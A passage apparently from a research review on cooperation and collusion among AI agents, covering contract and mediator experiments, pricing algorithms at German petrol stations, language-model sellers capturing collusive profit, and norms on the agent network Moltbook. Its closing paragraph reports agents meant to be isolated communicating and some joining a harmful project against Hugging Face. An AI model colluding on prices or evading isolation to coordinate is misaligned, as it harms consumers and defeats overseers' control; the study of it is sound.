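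Agents did poorly when only one player could reach the goal alone, since that player had no need to trade. Contracts that share final points can fix this. For example, if the weaker player lacks one chip, that player scores 0 and the stronger one scores 70. If the stronger player gives up the chip in return for 20 points at the end, the weaker player finishes with 55 and the stronger with 85. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts can raise cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieves, which supports *CoopEval*'s findings on contracts with evidence from a game that requires planning.

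### A comparison with a different winner

Cobben and colleagues also compared mechanisms, using six models and all 1,535 of their scenarios, but ranked them very differently. Before any intervention, the models chose the action best for the group 62 per cent of the time. A mediator raised this by 31 percentage points and a contract by only 3. Messages, side payments and contracts with penalties also helped.

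The tests differed in ways the mechanisms' names don't show. Cobben and colleagues changed only the text of the prompt, and their mediator recommends moves without making them. Such advice doesn't change the payoffs, so the models' large response suggests that they tend to do what a trusted adviser recommends. This tendency may not last if training or selection rewards agents for earning higher payoffs.

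Contracts increased crashes from 6 per cent to 38 per cent in games of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Messages increased them to 26 per cent. Models often drove straight on when told that the other driver would swerve. Chicken makes up a quarter of the scenarios, which helps to explain the poor average for contracts. The result also shows that a commitment can backfire when the best reply to a cooperative partner is to exploit that partner.

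Neither comparison covers the full range of mechanisms. *CoopEval* leaves out fines, punishment by peers, explicit norms and fine-tuning, and *GT-HarmBench* only describes its penalties in the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested all of these mechanisms alongside enforced contracts and working mediators on the same models and games, so any claim that contracts beat fines or fine-tuning has to rely on separate experiments with different baselines.

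### Cooperation with strangers

Agents in *CoopEval* know the payoff of every move, whereas those in the Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, had to work out for themselves what cooperation means. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams could change only the program around the model, such as the agent's memory and the questions it answers before acting.

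The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated a defence alliance between villages and played social dilemmas on a reality show. The final scenarios were new to the teams. In some, copies of an agent formed the majority and had to cope with a few outsiders, while in others the agent was the newcomer and had to fit in.

The average agent scored 0.43, where 0 is the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 the best. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline that tried to act rationally. Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Agents need the last two skills to follow norms and enforce them on others, so a mechanism that relies on norms and peer pressure would have worked less well with these agents.

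How well an agent did also depended on its partners. The first round pitted entries mainly against the organisers' own agents. When the five finalists and the baseline then played one another, the first-round leader came last under Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, and fourth of six under three other ranking methods. The winner had been fourth in the first round, only 24 Elo points behind the leader, which would give the leader an expected win rate of about 53 per cent against it. The first-round leader switched between several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while the winner looked for common ground and still pursued its own profit, but two agents are too few to prove that one approach is better.

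Smith and colleagues caution that several teams may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios, where they had scored much higher. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text. Today's models would probably score higher, but a developer would still be unwise to judge an agent by its results against a single set of partners.

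## Observations of agents in real markets, platforms and company systems

In the experiments above, researchers chose the game, the payoffs and the partners. Agents in everyday use deal with real customers and competitors, and they sometimes do things nobody thought to test. But observers can rarely replay events with one rule changed, and they often do not know which program is acting, what its instructions are or whether a person is steering it.

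### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best field evidence concerns pricing software, which became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that after a station adopted the software, its margin (price minus tax and the wholesale cost of fuel) rose only if the station had local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

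Stations do not disclose what software they use, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from prices, which German stations must report within a minute of any change. Using reports for 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018, they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks of each other. More than half of the adopters changed in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software reached the market. According to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the published version uses four measures, including reactions to oil prices and local weather, and classes about a fifth of stations as adopters.

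Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competition, so their margins might have changed anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may subsidise software for all its stations, and its reasons should have little to do with conditions on one street. The estimates would still be wrong if brands changed their pricing in some other way at the same time. The 2021 version gives these results:

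| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

A driver filling a 50-litre tank would pay about €1.60 more if the pump price rose by the whole increase in margin. The researchers conclude that the software weakened competition, because better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices should also have helped stations without competitors.

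The timing fits this explanation, since margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Such matching can deter price cuts without a contract or an announced norm, because a station that undercuts its rival gains few customers before the rival matches its price, much as a defector gains only one good round against an agent playing Trigger.

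The result for two-station markets rests on only about 100 areas where both stations adopted the software. It is also unclear what the programs were doing. One supplier, a2i Systems, told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, although a trade magazine had reported that its software was available there. If both stations in an area used the same supplier, its program might have coordinated them directly. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out. Adopting the software would not in itself break competition law in most countries, because a violation generally requires communication between companies.

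### How simple learners come to charge high prices

A 2020 simulation by Emilio Calvano and colleagues offers an explanation. Sellers set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. They could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts before returning to high prices.

A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the prices in the previous round. It tries out different prices for a while and then always picks the one with the highest estimate. After each round, it updates only the entry for the price it charged:

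new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the future. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that such sellers can settle on high prices simply because they never learn that undercutting is profitable.

The standard prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen if cooperating means charging a high price. Let α be 0.5 and δ be 0.8, with all estimates starting at zero. Suppose both sellers charge the high price in every trial round. Each seller's estimate for charging it again rises to 1, then to 1.9, and eventually approaches 10. Their estimates for undercutting stay at zero because neither has tried it. When the trials end, both keep the high price for good, even though undercutting would earn 3 points in the next round instead of 2. Two sellers that charged the low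 price throughout the trials would keep that price for the same reason.

Such luck may be rare. If each seller chose at random in five trial rounds, both would pick the high price every time in only one case in 1,024. Sellers that favour whichever price has earned more so far would both pick the high price more often. Chica and colleagues base their bound on this one sequence of trials, so it is a minimum probability, and high prices could be much more common in practice.

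The naive learners described earlier ended up defecting in the same game. They followed the true slope of their payoff, which always favoured defection, whereas a Q-learner learns only from the results of actions it has tried. Calvano's sellers also saw the previous round's prices, so they could learn to retaliate, which is impossible in a one-shot game. The outcomes therefore differ because of how the agents learn and what they remember, not because of whether the game is about prices. Q-learners can also cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as Bertrand and colleagues showed in 2025 for two players that share one Q-table and start with optimistic estimates.

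Economists call high prices genuine collusion if the threat of punishment sustains them, and spurious collusion if the sellers have not discovered that undercutting is profitable. A seller that keeps experimenting will eventually break up spurious collusion, but genuine collusion can survive because rivals retaliate against the experiment. The German stations matched price cuts, which looks more like genuine collusion, though a supplier could also have programmed them to do so.

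### Whether the simulations apply to real markets

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, doubt that sellers will keep using algorithms that end up with high prices by mistake. They study sellers that estimate demand from their own sales. In one of their simulated markets, demand apart from random noise is:

units sold = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

Suppose a seller ignores its rival, and the two happen to raise and lower their prices together. Raising its price by one unit then seems to reduce the seller's sales by only 0.6 units, because the rival's higher price sends some customers its way. The seller concludes that it can charge 2.08, the price two colluding sellers would charge. If the two experiment independently, the rival's price changes average out, and the seller measures the true loss of 1 unit. Both then end up charging the competitive price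 of 1.56.

Wu and Zeevi prove that when sellers ignore their rivals' prices, prices become competitive if the sellers never stop experimenting, but can settle at many different levels if they experiment too little. A seller that takes its rivals' prices into account earns more than one that doesn't, so every owner has reason to choose an algorithm that does. Prices are competitive once all owners do this. But the sellers in this model maximise only their immediate revenue, so the proof does not cover sellers that keep prices high by threatening to retaliate.

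Explicit threats may not be necessary for high prices either. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues describe pairs of algorithms without explicit threats that lead to near-monopoly prices. Neither owner can gain by switching to another algorithm, which makes this a stronger result than algorithms learning high prices by mistake.

The simulations may also be weak evidence about the software that companies use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a review by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. It also cites work in which algorithms that learned to collude in one market stopped when researchers moved them to another.

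For sellers run by language models, the outcome depends heavily on the model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested inexpensive models by putting four copies of each in a version of Calvano's market. Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 per cent and DeepSeek's model 24 per cent. GPT-5 nano captured none, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. A regulator who knows only that a seller uses "AI pricing" can therefore predict little about how it will behave. The experiments with warnings and penalties described earlier suggest that regulators can reduce such collusion once they find it.

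### Signs of norms on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. It opened in January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that owners install on their own computers. They regularly download a checklist from Moltbook of things to do there. The site has thousands of topic-based communities, so researchers can observe whether agents develop and enforce norms outside an experiment.

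Some agents seem to object to risky advice. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from a data set covering 14,490 agents. They classed the 18.4 per cent of posts that contained words such as "run", "use" or "must" as instructing others, and comments that contained warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" as enforcing a norm. Posts with instructions drew a larger share of warnings than other posts, and hardly any insults.

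The word lists are a weak test of enforcement. If one agent explains how to use a password manager and another agrees that reusing passwords is unsafe, the method counts the first as a risky instruction and the second as a rebuke. The researchers also could not tell whether any agent followed the instructions or changed its behaviour after a warning. An agent's caution may also come from its owner. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes sample rules requiring an agent to distrust other agents and ignore instructions in their posts.

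Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, looked for norms in a month of activity by 148,335 agents. They grouped similar posts within each of the 189 communities that had at least 100 posts, then asked a language model whether each group followed a clear convention. In 130 communities, at least one group did. They checked the model on automated posts that create units of a cryptocurrency token, which a simple program can recognise by their format, and it identified these almost perfectly. However, spotting a fixed format is easier than telling a norm from a habit, since a norm also requires agents to disapprove of those who break it.

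Feng and colleagues did find disapproval of the token posts, which spread into communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. Agents wrote 886 distinct posts about them, and 305 of these were complaints, some from communities that had received no token posts. But the site had nearly 600,000 token posts in total, and a complaint carries no penalty for the poster.

### Convergence without adaptation

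Communities can also become more uniform without any agent adopting a norm. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 active communities over 100 days, using a data set of about 179,000 agents. They tracked how similar in meaning each community's posts were from week to week. Similarity clearly rose in 12 communities and clearly fell in eight. The site as a whole became more varied, and the communities' vocabularies grew further apart.

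Long-term agents did not change how they wrote. Newcomers' first posts already resembled those of the community they had joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active for longer. If 60 of a community's 100 agents write in a similar style, and 90 per cent of them stay for another month compared with 60 per cent of the others, the similar group's share rises from 60 to 69 per cent, although no agent has learned anything. Selection of this kind also changed the mix of agents in the earlier examples.

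Votes may contribute, but probably not much. After allowing for differences such as post length and community size, the researchers found that posts closer to a community's usual content scored higher. A rise of 0.1 on their similarity scale, where 1 means identical in meaning, went with a score only about 3 per cent higher. That link might also exist because better posts are both more typical and more popular.

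### Whether the communities work as communities

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is much of a community for norms to govern. The study covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. More than 91 per cent of post authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on sites used by people. The researchers found no evidence that agents enforced norms, and only 1,084 comments received a downvote. The chess community discussed everything except chess, and 92.5 per cent of the 863 communities with enough posts to judge covered nearly every topic.

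This is compatible with much of what the other studies found. *MoltNet* counts a community as having a convention if it has one recurring type of post, even if its other posts are about anything at all. Li and colleagues selected 42 of more than 8,000 communities for being large and active over many weeks, so their results describe the most established ones. The disagreement about enforcement is largely about what counts as enforcement. Agents sometimes complained, but they almost never used the one sanction the site gave them, and agents that do not return to a discussion will not see any objections.

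Zerhoudi and colleagues also traced much of the agents' behaviour to Moltbook's instructions. They compared archived copies of the instructions and measured what happened after each change. For example, 63 per cent of posts went to a single general forum, but every example in the instructions used that forum, so agents may not have worked out this convention among themselves.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened next |
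|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on new agents, including 3 posts and 20 comments on the first day | Actions per new agent on the first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general forum | Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following other agents | Daily posts rose by 160%, and the share of spam nearly doubled |
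| About 1 March | No posting merely because time has passed, and a reminder to upvote | Daily posts fell by 48%, and comments with upvotes rose from 4.4 to 4.8% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that firm limits change what agents do, while suggestions do so only if they become a step in the checklist. However, these are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed at the same time. According to Feng and colleagues, token posts made up 96 per cent of all posts on 9 February, the day after the limits on new agents took effect. Some of the drop in first-day activity may therefore reflect a wave of newcomers built only to create tokens. The limits also did not fully hold, since new agents still averaged 3.6 posts on their first day.

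Despite the ban on promoting cryptocurrency, such promotion rose from 15 to 53 per cent of the general forum after the changes of 25 February. The agents' owners could hope to make money by breaking this rule, whereas most agents gained nothing by posting merely because time had passed. The written ban on dividing a market, in the experiments above, had little effect for the same reason.

### People behind the agents

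People may have written or prompted much of what looks like agents' behaviour on Moltbook. A security flaw let anyone post under any agent's name, and about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed to have. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing, since an agent that follows its checklist should post at regular intervals:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

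Ning Li scored agents on how irregular the gaps between their posts were. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours scores 1.3. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the two weeks studied, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which suggests that people prompted them. After a 44-hour security shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 per cent were irregular, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, as one would expect if their owners were paying attention.

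The method probably overstates people's influence, because during those two weeks Moltbook changed how often it told agents to check the site, from every four hours to every 30 minutes. An agent that followed these instructions exactly and posted at every check could have had ten four-hour gaps followed by 80 half-hour gaps. It would score 1.24 and look as if a person had been prompting it. Even so, the studies of norms on Moltbook do not show how many of the warnings and complaints came from agents acting on their own.

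### Coordination that nobody designed

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another although they were meant to be isolated, and about 700 of them joined a harmful project against the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents can therefore coordinate without a mechanism designed for it, and do so for harmful purposes.
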